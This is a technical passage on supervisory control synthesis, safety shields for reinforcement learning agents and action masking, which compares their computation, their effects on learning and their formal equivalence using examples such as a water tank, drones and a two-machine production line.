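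Hendriks and colleagues point out that these figures are only a rough guide to difficulty, because a larger set of states can have a smaller diagram. The worst case is still quadratic in the size of the state space. Much of the recent progress comes from ordering the questions better and doing fewer redundant steps, which helps on many models but isn't guaranteed to help on a given one. Hendriks and colleagues conclude that complex models still need faster methods, even when engineers split the problem into parts. They measured version 4.0 of Eclipse ESCET, from June 2024. Version 11.0 came out in March 2026 and may well do better.

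Splitting a supervisor into several smaller ones can greatly reduce the total number of states. Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues (2025), in *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, study a small production line for training engineers, with six stations, 28 actuators and 59 sensors. Under a single supervisor, it has 2.2 × 10²⁵ states. An earlier method groups components that appear in the same requirements, arranges the groups in a tree and computes a supervisor for each group that needs one. This gives 24 supervisors, whose controlled state spaces total 50,638 states. Baubekova and colleagues also look within the groups for components that appear in many requirements and treat those separately, which gives 50 supervisors and a total of 7,393 states.

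The choice of groups greatly affects the total number of states. In a smaller example with six components, the earlier grouping gives 18,118 states. Singling out one robot arm across the whole system raises the total to 125,880, because nearly everything else falls into one large group. Also singling out the robot, but only within that group, reduces the total to 5,089.

*Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) reports a similar problem with a method that builds a controller piece by piece, for specifications that can also require something to happen eventually. The method can often handle larger systems than an all-at-once computation. It does worse when it combines loosely connected components early, because the intermediate result then has nearly one state for every combination of the components' states.

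The total for the production line also leaves out the work of checking that the combined supervisors are nonblocking. Baubekova and colleagues note that their separate supervisors together obey every requirement and forbid only controllable events. For prefix-closed requirements, the combination is also nonblocking and maximally permissive. For other requirements, engineers still have to do the check, and in general the work it takes has the same exponential growth that splitting was meant to avoid.

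## How is a shield computed, and what does it do to learning?

A supervisor is computed from two automata, one for the plant and one for the rule. A shield for a learning agent is computed in a very similar way, but its inventors came to the idea from hardware design. Their first shields enforced a rule without a model of a plant.

### Correcting a circuit without delay

Earlier methods of enforcing rules on a running program halt it when it breaks a rule, insert or suppress actions, or delay actions until they are known to be harmless. Bloem and colleagues point out that these methods don't work for hardware. A circuit produces an output at every time step, so the shield has to replace a wrong output in the same step, without knowing future inputs.

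Two of the rules for their traffic lights, "never both green" and "both red when an emergency vehicle approaches", concern only the present moment, so a shield can enforce them this way with three logic gates and no memory. The third rule, that both lights must turn red before green passes from one road to the other, depends on the past. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller gives green to both roads. The shield can change this to "farm road green" or to "both red", but different outputs are legal after each. Bloem and colleagues assume that the intended output was legal. Their shield tracks both possibilities and drops one when a later output contradicts it.

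*K-stabilization* keeps a shield's corrections short. When the circuit's output would make a violation unavoidable, a k-stabilizing shield may depart from the circuit's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, including the present one. If the circuit makes a second mistake during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer has to stay close to the circuit's outputs.

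The traffic-light shield has k = 1. Bloem and colleagues planted a bug that occasionally made the controller switch the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield turned both lights red for one step and then let the highway turn green. Keeping the farm road green would also have been legal at that moment, but the shield would have needed a second correction because the controller gave green to the highway again in the next step.

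For some rules, no k is large enough. Suppose a circuit with two outputs must either always keep the first off or always keep the first on and the second off. If it begins with both on, the shield has to pick one of the two patterns. If the circuit then follows the other pattern, the shield has to override it forever.

Bloem and colleagues also computed shields for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data connection. They combined its rules into larger and larger sets and stopped any computation that took more than an hour.

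| Rules enforced | States in the combined automaton | Output signals | Smallest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 seconds |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 seconds |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 seconds |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | unknown | over 3,600 seconds |

In the worst case, the time to compute a shield grows exponentially with the number of states in the rules' automaton, because the shield may have to track any subset of those states. The number of signals also affects the time. Two rule sets in the table have 12 states each, but one took a tenth of a second and the other did not finish. Bloem and colleagues expect this growth to matter little in practice, since a system's critical rules are usually few and simple.

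A correction can also leave the circuit's internal state inconsistent with its surroundings. In one test, a planted bug made the arbiter start a new data transfer one step too early. The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter's internal state still recorded a transfer in progress, so the arbiter started no other transfer until the blocked one would have ended.

### From a rule to a list of safe actions

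A learning agent acts on a physical or simulated world, and a rule alone does not tell the shield when to step in. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, and how long before depends on how quickly it can slow down. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add a model of the environment and build the shield in five steps:

1. Write the rule as a *specification automaton*. At each time step it reads a pair (l, a), where the label l describes the safety-relevant part of the current state and a is the agent's action. Sequences that break the rule lead out of the automaton's safe states. A designer can also write the rule as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and have software translate it.
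2. Write an *abstraction* of the environment, which is a second automaton that reads the same pairs. It has to be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. It contains no probabilities, and it can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.
3. Combine the two automata into a *safety game*. A game state g consists of one state from each automaton. In every round the environment chooses a label, then the system chooses an action, and a function δ gives the next game state, δ(g, l, a).
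4. Compute the *winning region* W, the set of game states from which the system can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.
5. In game state g with label l, give the agent the list {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

The fourth step works backwards from the set of unsafe states, repeatedly adding every state from which the environment can force the game into the set, whatever the system does. The states left outside the set form W. Könighofer and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the size of the game graph. In their drone example, the wind can turn both "north" and "east" into a crash when the drone is in a cell beside a building, so the algorithm adds that cell first. It then adds cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, then three.

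Alshiekh and colleagues count a play as won if the environment ever does something that the abstraction rules out. In symbols, if F is the set of safe states of the specification automaton, with state set Q, and F<sub>M</sub> is the set of safe states of the abstraction, with state set Q<sub>M</sub>, then the safe states of the game are

(F × Q<sub>M</sub>) ∪ (Q × (Q<sub>M</sub> \ F<sub>M</sub>)).

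The second part calls a state safe even if the rule is broken there. Without it, the environment could win by making an impossible move, such as filling a half-empty tank in one second, and the winning region might well be empty. The shield therefore only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. It offers no protection once the real environment leaves the abstraction, because every action then counts as winning.

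The shield follows the action that the environment receives, so it can always determine the next game state. It therefore doesn't need to infer the agent's intended action, a step that complicated the hardware shield.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the inflow valve is open, and none when it is closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, but it isn't told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level and has to learn this.

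The product game has 602 states, most of them winning. One state represents all rule violations, and another represents all departures from the abstraction.

The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres per second flow in while nothing flows out. The level can therefore rise from 93 litres to 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach the forbidden 100. A closed valve must also stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

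Neither threshold is in the specification, which gives only the tank's limits and the three-second requirement. The game solver derives both thresholds by looking ahead and assuming the worst case each time. In one game state, closing the valve would do no harm if the level stayed constant, but the abstraction also allows the level to fall, so the shield forbids closing the valve.

### Lists, replacements and rankings

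A pre-shield works only with a learning algorithm that accepts a list of safe actions. After each decision, the shield must receive the action the agent picked in order to update its own state.

A post-shield checks each action a that the agent proposes. If δ(g, l, a) is in W, the shield passes the action on. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, which the designer can fix in advance for each situation. This works with any agent, including one that has finished training and follows a fixed policy, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

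A fixed substitute may be very different from the action the agent chose. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield chooses an action itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

After the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent observes the reward for the executed action but also has to choose what reward to record for the action it proposed. If it records a punishment, it learns to avoid proposing unsafe actions without carrying them out. If it records the reward that the substitute earned, it does not learn to avoid them. The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases, because even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. Learning is faster if the agent proposes a ranking of actions, since it can then update its estimates for every rejected action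 in a single step.

### Why the shield forbids no more than it must

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. If the shield forbids an action a after some history, then a leads out of the winning region, so the environment can force a violation using only moves the abstraction allows. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps.

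Suppose the environment chooses its next move at random among all those the abstraction allows. Such an environment fits the abstraction and could have produced the same history. Whatever the agent does after a, the moves that lead to a violation have a positive probability. The shield cannot rule out this environment, so it has to forbid a.

The proof holds relative to the abstraction. If the abstraction lets water flow in at 4 litres per second when the real limit is 2, the shield will close the valve earlier than necessary but still be minimally interfering under the theorem. The proof also makes no distinction between a one-in-a-million event and a common one. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too conservative, and some shields instead limit the probability of a violation.

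### Why learning still converges

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can still find the best policy a shield permits, even though the shield's overrides change what the agent experiences. They treat the environment and the shield together as a new Markov decision process, in which each state combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. For a pre-shield, the new process lacks the unsafe actions, and the remaining actions keep their transition probabilities. An algorithm that finds an optimal policy in every Markov decision process will therefore find one here. That policy may be worse than the best policy without the shield.

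The argument requires the agent to observe the shield's state. In the tank, whether the shield allows the valve to close can depend on when the valve last moved as well as on the water level, so an agent that observes only the level cannot always tell whether closing is allowed. If the rule concerns only the present moment and the current label determines the state of the abstraction, the shield needs no memory and the agent does not need this extra information.

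A post-shield must also choose its substitutes by a fixed rule. The rule may be random, but its probabilities must not change over time, or the combined system would no longer be a Markov decision process with fixed transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that changes as new data come in, so the convergence argument does not cover it while it is changing. The argument also does not help with algorithms that have no convergence guarantee even without a shield, as is common when a neural network represents the policy.

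### Experiments with shielded agents

The 2017 experiments were small, and every shield with a reported time took at most two seconds to compute.

| Task | What the shield prevents | Time to compute | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions of a 9 × 9 grid | Crashes, and more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations, best path found in one setting |
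| Car driving around a block | Crashes into walls | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
| Submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* | Running out of oxygen, and surfacing too early without divers | Not reported | No violations, same performance |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, switching the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Best policy found much sooner |

*Seaquest* shows how much an abstraction can leave out. The agent learned from the images on the screen, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, all read from the game's internal state. In the car experiment, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

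Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 experiment with two drones used a more recent learning algorithm, a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that accepts a list of forbidden actions. The shield's model treats the second drone as an adversary, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. The shielded and unshielded agents ended with similar rewards, averaged over five runs, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone, from the start.

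Such experiments used to require a good deal of programming because Tempest, the tool that computed the drone's shield, runs from the command line, and users had to read its output into their own learning software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that does this for them. It computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. The user sets the highest acceptable risk, and the library wraps the learning environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action in a state is safe enough, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

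The user still has to supply a model of the environment and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of that model. For a set of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, the software writes the model itself, and no translation is needed. In one of these worlds, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and loses 1 when caught and 0.01 at each step. With the acceptable risk set to zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

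These results favour shields, but they come from tasks where safety was a large part of the difficulty and an accurate model was available.

### When a shield slows learning

Könighofer and colleagues list several ways a shield can hinder learning. An agent that never visits unsafe states may learn less, because visiting them can help it understand its task and generalise. A restrictive shield may also prevent the agent from finding the best policy. In another of their drone experiments, a shield that allowed no risk made the drone take the long way around a building, and the final reward was lower than with shields that allowed a little risk. A post-shield can also slow exploration by overriding the agent's choices, and make it harder for the agent to connect an action with its reward.

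They suggest that the post-shield substitute an action similar to the proposed one, or the agent's second choice, and that the agent credit the reward to the action that the shield executed. Crediting the executed action does not suit every learning algorithm. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares ways of recording a corrected step, using five algorithms with ten runs each to stabilise a simulated quadrotor. When the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, crediting the executed action made learning worse, most strongly with PPO. PPO is designed to learn from actions that its current policy chose, which excludes the shield's replacements. The advice better suits algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that they did not choose.

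In the quadrotor tests, agents did best when the training data recorded the action they proposed and the reward they received, minus a penalty if the shield had to correct the action. They outperformed the average unshielded agent. The 2017 grid world with a moving opponent gave the opposite result. Only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path, while agents with penalties settled for a worse one. The two experiments differ in algorithm, task and type of action, so it is unclear which difference matters, and a designer should probably try training with and without a penalty.

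Penalties have a clearer purpose when actions are continuous, such as the thrust of a rotor. In this setting, a common kind of post-shield executes the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) explains that many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and therefore the same return, so the agent cannot distinguish slightly unsafe proposals from very unsafe ones. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the executed one.

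When the shield is switched on also matters. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. The average cost was 6,912 for an agent that trained with the shield and 11,371 for one that received it only after training, because the second agent's policy relied on actions that the shield then blocked. Brorholt and colleagues tried to improve the second agent by changing how the substitute actions were chosen. Choosing them to minimise cost reduced the average to 10,768, while following the agent's own preferences raised it to 11,493.

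An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data does not explore, so a shield cannot disturb its exploration. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a shield helped most when data were scarce and did not prevent the agent from learning near-optimal policies when it had more data.

### What the computation costs

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of features in the model. A long temporal-logic formula can also produce a very large automaton. Shield designers therefore try to leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

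Continuous quantities such as speed and height pose a further problem, because a game solver needs a finite number of states. One solution is to divide the state space into a grid of small cells and work out which cells each action can lead to. Doing this rigorously is slow. For a ball that a player must keep bouncing, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues needed 41 hours to compute a shield that is safe by construction, on a grid of 3.6 million cells. When they instead simulated the ball from 16 evenly spaced points in each cell, the same grid took 19 minutes. The simulations can miss a rare outcome, so there is only statistical evidence, not a proof, that the faster shield is safe. No violations occurred in a million test runs in which it shielded an agent that acted at random.

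A shield must also fit into the memory of the device that uses it. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the sampling method and then merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. For the bouncing ball, the tool computed a shield with 1,430,000 cells in 218 seconds and reduced it to 2,972 regions in another 53. A simple version of the water tank took a tenth of a second and ended with 24 regions. A voltage converter took 24 minutes, though its grid had a tenth as many cells as the ball's, because its behaviour is more random and the tool had to simulate each starting point 20 times.

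TempestPy lists every state of its model individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to describe whole sets of states symbolically instead. Bloem and colleagues already used binary decision diagrams, which represent sets of states this way, for most of the computation of their hardware shields in 2015. Eclipse ESCET also uses these diagrams to compute supervisors.

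## How does action masking differ from shielding?

An action mask can encode a shield's list of safe actions or a list taken from the rules of a game. The learning algorithm handles both lists the same way, so the important difference is where they come from.

### Inside the policy network

A policy network typically produces one score for each action. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

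To mask the first action, the program replaces that action's score with a very large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. The probabilities become 0, 0.731 and 0.269. The second action is still e times as likely as the third, so the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining actions.

Masking also changes what the network learns. *Policy gradient* algorithms adjust the network in proportion to the return and to the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. For the chosen action's score, this gradient is 1 minus the action's probability. For every other score, it is minus that action's probability. If the agent picks the second action, the gradient is

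- (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090) without the mask, and
- (0, 0.269, −0.269) with it.

The first entry is zero with the mask because the network's own score for that action no longer affects the result.

The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the masked gradient is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, which is the policy the agent follows.

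Algorithms that learn a value for each action, such as Q-learning, need the mask in two places. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent must choose the best allowed action, and that the update must consider only allowed actions in the next state. Otherwise the agent may base a state's value on an action it can never take there.

### Masks and penalties

The older way to discourage invalid actions is to penalise them. In 2020, Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which the agent had to harvest resources. The agent earned 1 point for each resource a worker picked up and another for each delivery. Each order named a unit by its map position, and usually only two units could take orders, so most positions were invalid. The mask excluded invalid units and attack targets but still allowed some other kinds of invalid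 order. Agents without the mask lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid order. All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs.

| Map | Chance that a random position is valid | Return with mask | Best return with penalties | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
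| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

With the mask, the agent found its first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. With penalties, it took 1.6% to 3.4% of the training time to find one on the 10 × 10 map, and it never learned the task there. With the largest penalty, the agent failed even on the smallest map, where it learned to give no invalid orders but harvested nothing.

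Huang and Ontañón also tested a faulty kind of masking that draws actions from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the example above, this would lower the first action's score after every positive return, even though the agent never tried it. On the largest map, agents trained this way took 49% of the training time to master the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. Their policies also changed far more between updates. On the smallest map, however, they earned more than any other agent because they learned to cross the map for extra resources.

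Why do agents without masks struggle? Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use the example of an agent that walks down a corridor to a staircase. "Descend" is invalid everywhere in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. For a simplified network, they prove that the probability of descending at the staircase is at most

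e<sup>−K</sup>/n,

where n is the number of actions and K grows with every update before the first visit. The proof assumes that the network represents the staircase and the corridor in sufficiently similar ways.

In experiments with Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. Rewarding the agent for keeping its choices random limits the fall but does not prevent it. The agents eventually recovered, and the best network architecture reached an average return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The gap is much smaller than in µRTS, so with enough training a mask may affect learning speed more than the final result.

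*VAM* (2026), which uses masks to train language models to play chess, ends a game with a penalty when the model picks a move outside the mask. In theory, as the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy gives such moves zero probability, just as a mask would. But the µRTS results show that a large penalty can keep an agent from ever finding a good policy.

### Removing the mask after training

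Masked training does not teach the network to score forbidden actions low. In the three-action example, the forbidden action's score may still be 2 at the end of training, because its gradient was always zero. If the mask were then removed, the agent would choose that action about two times in three. In a real network, the score can drift as shared parameters change, but training does not specifically lower it.

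When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask in µRTS, agents kept between 43% and 84% of their return. On the 16 × 16 map, they chose an invalid unit about 165 times per episode of at most 200 steps. Zabounidis and colleagues found a larger drop in Craftax, where the return fell from 45.6 to −0.9.

To fix this, they train the network to predict which actions are valid, using the true mask as the training target. After training, the prediction can replace the mask. The best agent trained this way scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which may be good enough for a game, but a mask that is sometimes wrong cannot provide a shield's guarantee.

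Sometimes the true mask takes too much computation even during training. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of a program that refines a building design, where checking a single change may require extensive simulation. They study agents that learn the mask by trying actions. In their model, an action is valid if a weighted sum of d known features is positive, and each attempt reveals the exact sum. Every informative attempt gives a new linear equation for the d unknown weights, so an agent that avoids actions it already knows are invalid makes at most d invalid attempts. They criticise penalising invalid actions because a penalty mixes this exact information with a noisy reward. Their agent still has to make mistakes to learn, which is acceptable for a design program but not for a drone flying between buildings.

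### Masking, replacement and projection

Masking is one of three common ways to restrict an agent to safe actions. The other two are forms of post-shielding. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action, which may be random or come from a backup controller, and *projection* substitutes the closest safe action.

The choice between random replacement and masking affects how the agent explores. Suppose again that the first of the three actions is unsafe. Random replacement divides its probability of 0.665 equally between the other two, raising them to 0.577 and 0.423. Masking raises them to 0.731 and 0.269, so random replacement tries the less favoured action more often.

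*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using the same safe states for each method. No protected agent violated the safety rule, but unprotected agents still violated it after their training had levelled off. On the quadrotor, random replacement gave the highest average reward and required the least intervention.

Masking was at a disadvantage here because three of the five learning algorithms used continuous actions. For these, the mask could only shrink the full range of actions to a smaller box with the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions. Projection moved unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set, which often left few safe actions at the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes made the projection impossible to compute. The paper recommends masking for discrete actions, where it is easy to implement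 and performs well, and favours replacement for continuous ones. Replacement can also take less computation, since it needs only one known safe alternative, while a discrete mask has to check every action.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) later removed the restriction to boxes, with three masks for continuous actions that work with more general shapes. The "ray mask" shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre of the safe set. For example, suppose actions run from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.2 to 0.6. The ray mask turns a proposal of 1 into 0.6 and a proposal of 0.6 into 0.4. Projection would turn both into 0.6, so the agent could not learn which was better. The drawback is that the ray mask also changes proposals that were already safe.

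Stolz and colleagues compared their masks with random replacement on four tasks, using PPO. In a navigation task, the average return was −60 with replacement and between −20 and 19 with the masks. For a walking robot with a limit on its power, the average return was 235 with replacement and 1,444 or 1,942 with the two masks they tested. On two quadrotor tasks, masks and replacement did about equally well. Replacement's earlier lead was therefore probably due in part to the crude mask it was compared with.

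Projection has improved too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compares treating the projection as part of the environment with building it into the policy network. The best achievable return is theoretically the same for both, but in practice, mapping many unsafe actions to the same safe one did more harm when the projection was inside the network, because the gradient through it vanishes in some directions. With suitable extra penalties during training, projection inside the network matched or beat projection in the environment across a range of environments.

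### Legal now or safe later

Authors use the two words differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mask as one form of shield. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) uses "masking" for filtering actions in advance and "shielding" for correcting violations, which would make a pre-shield a kind of masking. It is clearer to define masking as a way to apply a restriction and a shield as a way to compute one. The two are often used together. For example, Pranger and Könighofer's library computes a shield and passes it to PPO as a mask at every step.

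The difference matters when an action breaks no rule immediately but leads to a violation later. Suppose an agent decides when to start each machine on the production line with two machines and a one-part buffer. A mask that checks only for immediate violations stops the agent from starting machine 2 when the buffer is empty. But it lets the agent start machine 1 when the buffer is full, because starting the machine does not yet deliver a part.

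If machine 2 is busy at that moment, the agent can only wait. If machine 1 finishes first, the buffer overflows, which breaks the rule even though the agent followed the mask at every step.

A mask taken from the winning region forbids starting machine 1 whenever the buffer is full. Könighofer and colleagues explain that every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent inside it, whatever the environment does. So an agent that starts there and follows the mask never runs out of safe actions, if the model is right. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds the same condition into its safety check, which an action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one action that also passes.

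Looking one event ahead would be enough for the buffer, but not for every system. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, opening the valve at 94 litres can raise the level to 96 after one second and 98 after two, both allowed. The level can reach the forbidden 100 after three seconds, and the agent is not allowed to close the valve before then. No fixed number of steps works for all systems, so a game solver repeats its calculation until the result stops changing.

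The simple mask fails on the production line only because the agent cannot stop machine 1 from finishing. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) covers only the easier case in which a supervisor can disable every action. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) treats uncontrollable events as actions that the agent cannot prevent and accounts for them when setting the constraints.

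A designer who cannot compute a winning region needs a fallback for when the mask forbids every action. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing system that predicts all the places nearby vehicles could occupy and masks any manoeuvre that might cross them. If no manoeuvre remains, adaptive cruise control takes over. Without a fallback, the designer may not notice that every action is forbidden. For example, if a program replaces all three scores in the earlier example with −10⁸, they are equal again, so the softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of one third.

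## Is a shield mathematically a supervisor?

On the production line with two machines and a one-part buffer, the least restrictive supervisor forbids starting machine 1 whenever the buffer is full, and so does a mask taken from a winning region. They match because a pre-shield that comes from solving a safety game is exactly a maximally permissive supervisor, as long as the plant model makes the agent and the environment take turns. Without turns, the two can differ. Post-shields choose actions, which an ordinary supervisor cannot do.

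### A translation

Most parts of a shield have a direct counterpart in Ramadge and Wonham's theory.

| Shielded learning | Supervisory control |
|---|---|
| An action of the agent | A controllable event |
| The environment's response, which the shield reads as a label | An uncontrollable event |
| The abstraction, with an agent that may choose any action | The plant |
| The specification automaton | The specification |
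| A game state | A pair of a plant state and a specification state |
| The winning region W | The states that survive the deletion procedure |
| The list of safe actions, {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W} | The controllable events in f(w) |
| Minimal interference | Maximal permissiveness |
| The agent's policy | Whatever picks the next event, which the theory does not model |

Under this translation, the plant produces strings of alternating labels and actions, such as l₁ a₁ l₂ a₂. The shield reads every label and action, so it observes every event, as the basic theory assumes.

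Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to offer the agent at least one action at every step, whereas a supervisor may forbid all controllable events. Marked states can impose the same requirement on a supervisor. Suppose the designer marks the states in which the environment moves next and leaves the states in which the agent moves next unmarked. If every action is forbidden on the agent's turn, the plant is stuck in an unmarked state, which a nonblocking supervisor must prevent.

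With this marking, the game solver and the supervisor's procedure delete the same game states. Both begin with the states in which the rule is broken. Suppose they have deleted the same game states so far. The game solver next deletes a state g if the environment has some label l after which every action leads to a deleted state. In that case, the agent's turn after l can no longer reach a marked state, so the supervisor's procedure deletes it. The procedure then deletes g too, because no supervisor can prevent l. If some action after l still leads to a surviving state, that state is marked, so the procedure keeps the agent's turn. Since the same game states survive in both algorithms, the supervisor permits exactly the actions on the shield's list.

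### Moves that the model rules out

The two theories also treat impossible events alike. For a prefix-closed rule K, controllability means that every string w in K and every uncontrollable event σ satisfy

wσ ∉ L or wσ ∈ K.

The first alternative means that the rule need not allow for events that the plant cannot produce. The winning region has the same form. A state g belongs to W exactly when, for every label l,

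the abstraction rules out l, or δ(g, l, a) ∈ W for some action a.

Ramadge and Wonham get the first alternative by intersecting with L. Alshiekh and colleagues get it by counting the game as won once the environment does something outside the abstraction. (The match assumes that the abstraction rules out only moves of the environment, not actions of the agent.)

A shield lists every action after an event that the model rules out. Ehlers and colleagues similarly define their maximally permissive supervisor to permit every controllable event after a string that the supervised plant cannot generate. For them this is only a convention, since the choice has no effect while the model is correct.

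### The learner's place in the theory

Ehlers and colleagues say that they do not model how the plant chooses among the permitted events, and suggest that the choice may depend on features the model leaves out. A learned policy can make that choice. The agent is then part of the plant, even though a programmer would think of it as the controller.

The supervisor's guarantee holds however the agent chooses among the enabled events, so it holds before the agent has learned anything and while its policy changes. Control engineers have also paired supervisors with controllers that do not learn. Reniers and Cai describe earlier work on "supervised control", in which a supervisor disables some events and a separate controller triggers some of the remaining ones. A pre-shielded agent has the same structure, with a learned policy as the separate controller.

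### The two machines as a game

Turns matter in the following example, in which an agent runs the production line in rounds. In each round, the agent chooses *start 1*, *start 2* or *wait*, and then each busy machine may finish or keep working. The buffer rules are unchanged. The table compares the shield's list with the controllable events that the supervisor permits in the original plant, which has no rounds.

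| State | Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | Shield's list | Supervisor permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | idle | empty | idle | *start 1*, *wait* | *start 1* |
| B | working | empty | idle | *wait* | nothing |
| C | idle | full | idle | *start 2*, *wait* | *start 2* |
| D | working | full | idle | *start 2* | state deleted |
| E | idle | empty | working | *start 1*, *wait* | *start 1* |
| F | working | empty | working | *wait* | nothing |
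| G | idle | full | working | *wait* | nothing |
| H | working | full | working | state lost | state deleted |

The line starts in A. Among the six states it can reach from there, both controllers forbid *start 1* in C and G, and *start 2* in A and B. The shield's list also contains *wait*, which is not an event in the original plant.

The winning region nevertheless has seven states, while the supervisor keeps only six. The extra state is D, where machine 1 is working, the buffer is full and machine 2 is idle. In the game it is the agent's turn, so the agent can start machine 2 and empty the buffer before machine 1 can finish, but in the original plant *finish 1* may come first.

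A line that starts in A never reaches D under either controller, because it could get there only by starting machine 1 in C, which both forbid, or from H, which both avoid. The difference would matter if an operator switched the controller on while the line was already in D.

A small change in timing makes the two controllers differ in ordinary operation too. Suppose a machine cannot finish in the round it starts. The agent can then safely start machine 1 in C, because it gets another turn before the part is ready. The line moves to D, where the shield allows only *start 2*. The supervisor for the original plant still forbids *start 1* in C.

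The disagreement arises because the plant models differ. If an engineer writes the rounds and the delay into the supervisor's plant, with the marking described above, the deletion procedure gives the same answer as the shield's calculation. Which model is right depends on how the real production line behaves. If machine 1 can deliver its part while the command to machine 2 is still in transit, the model without turns is right and the shield's calculation is unsafe.

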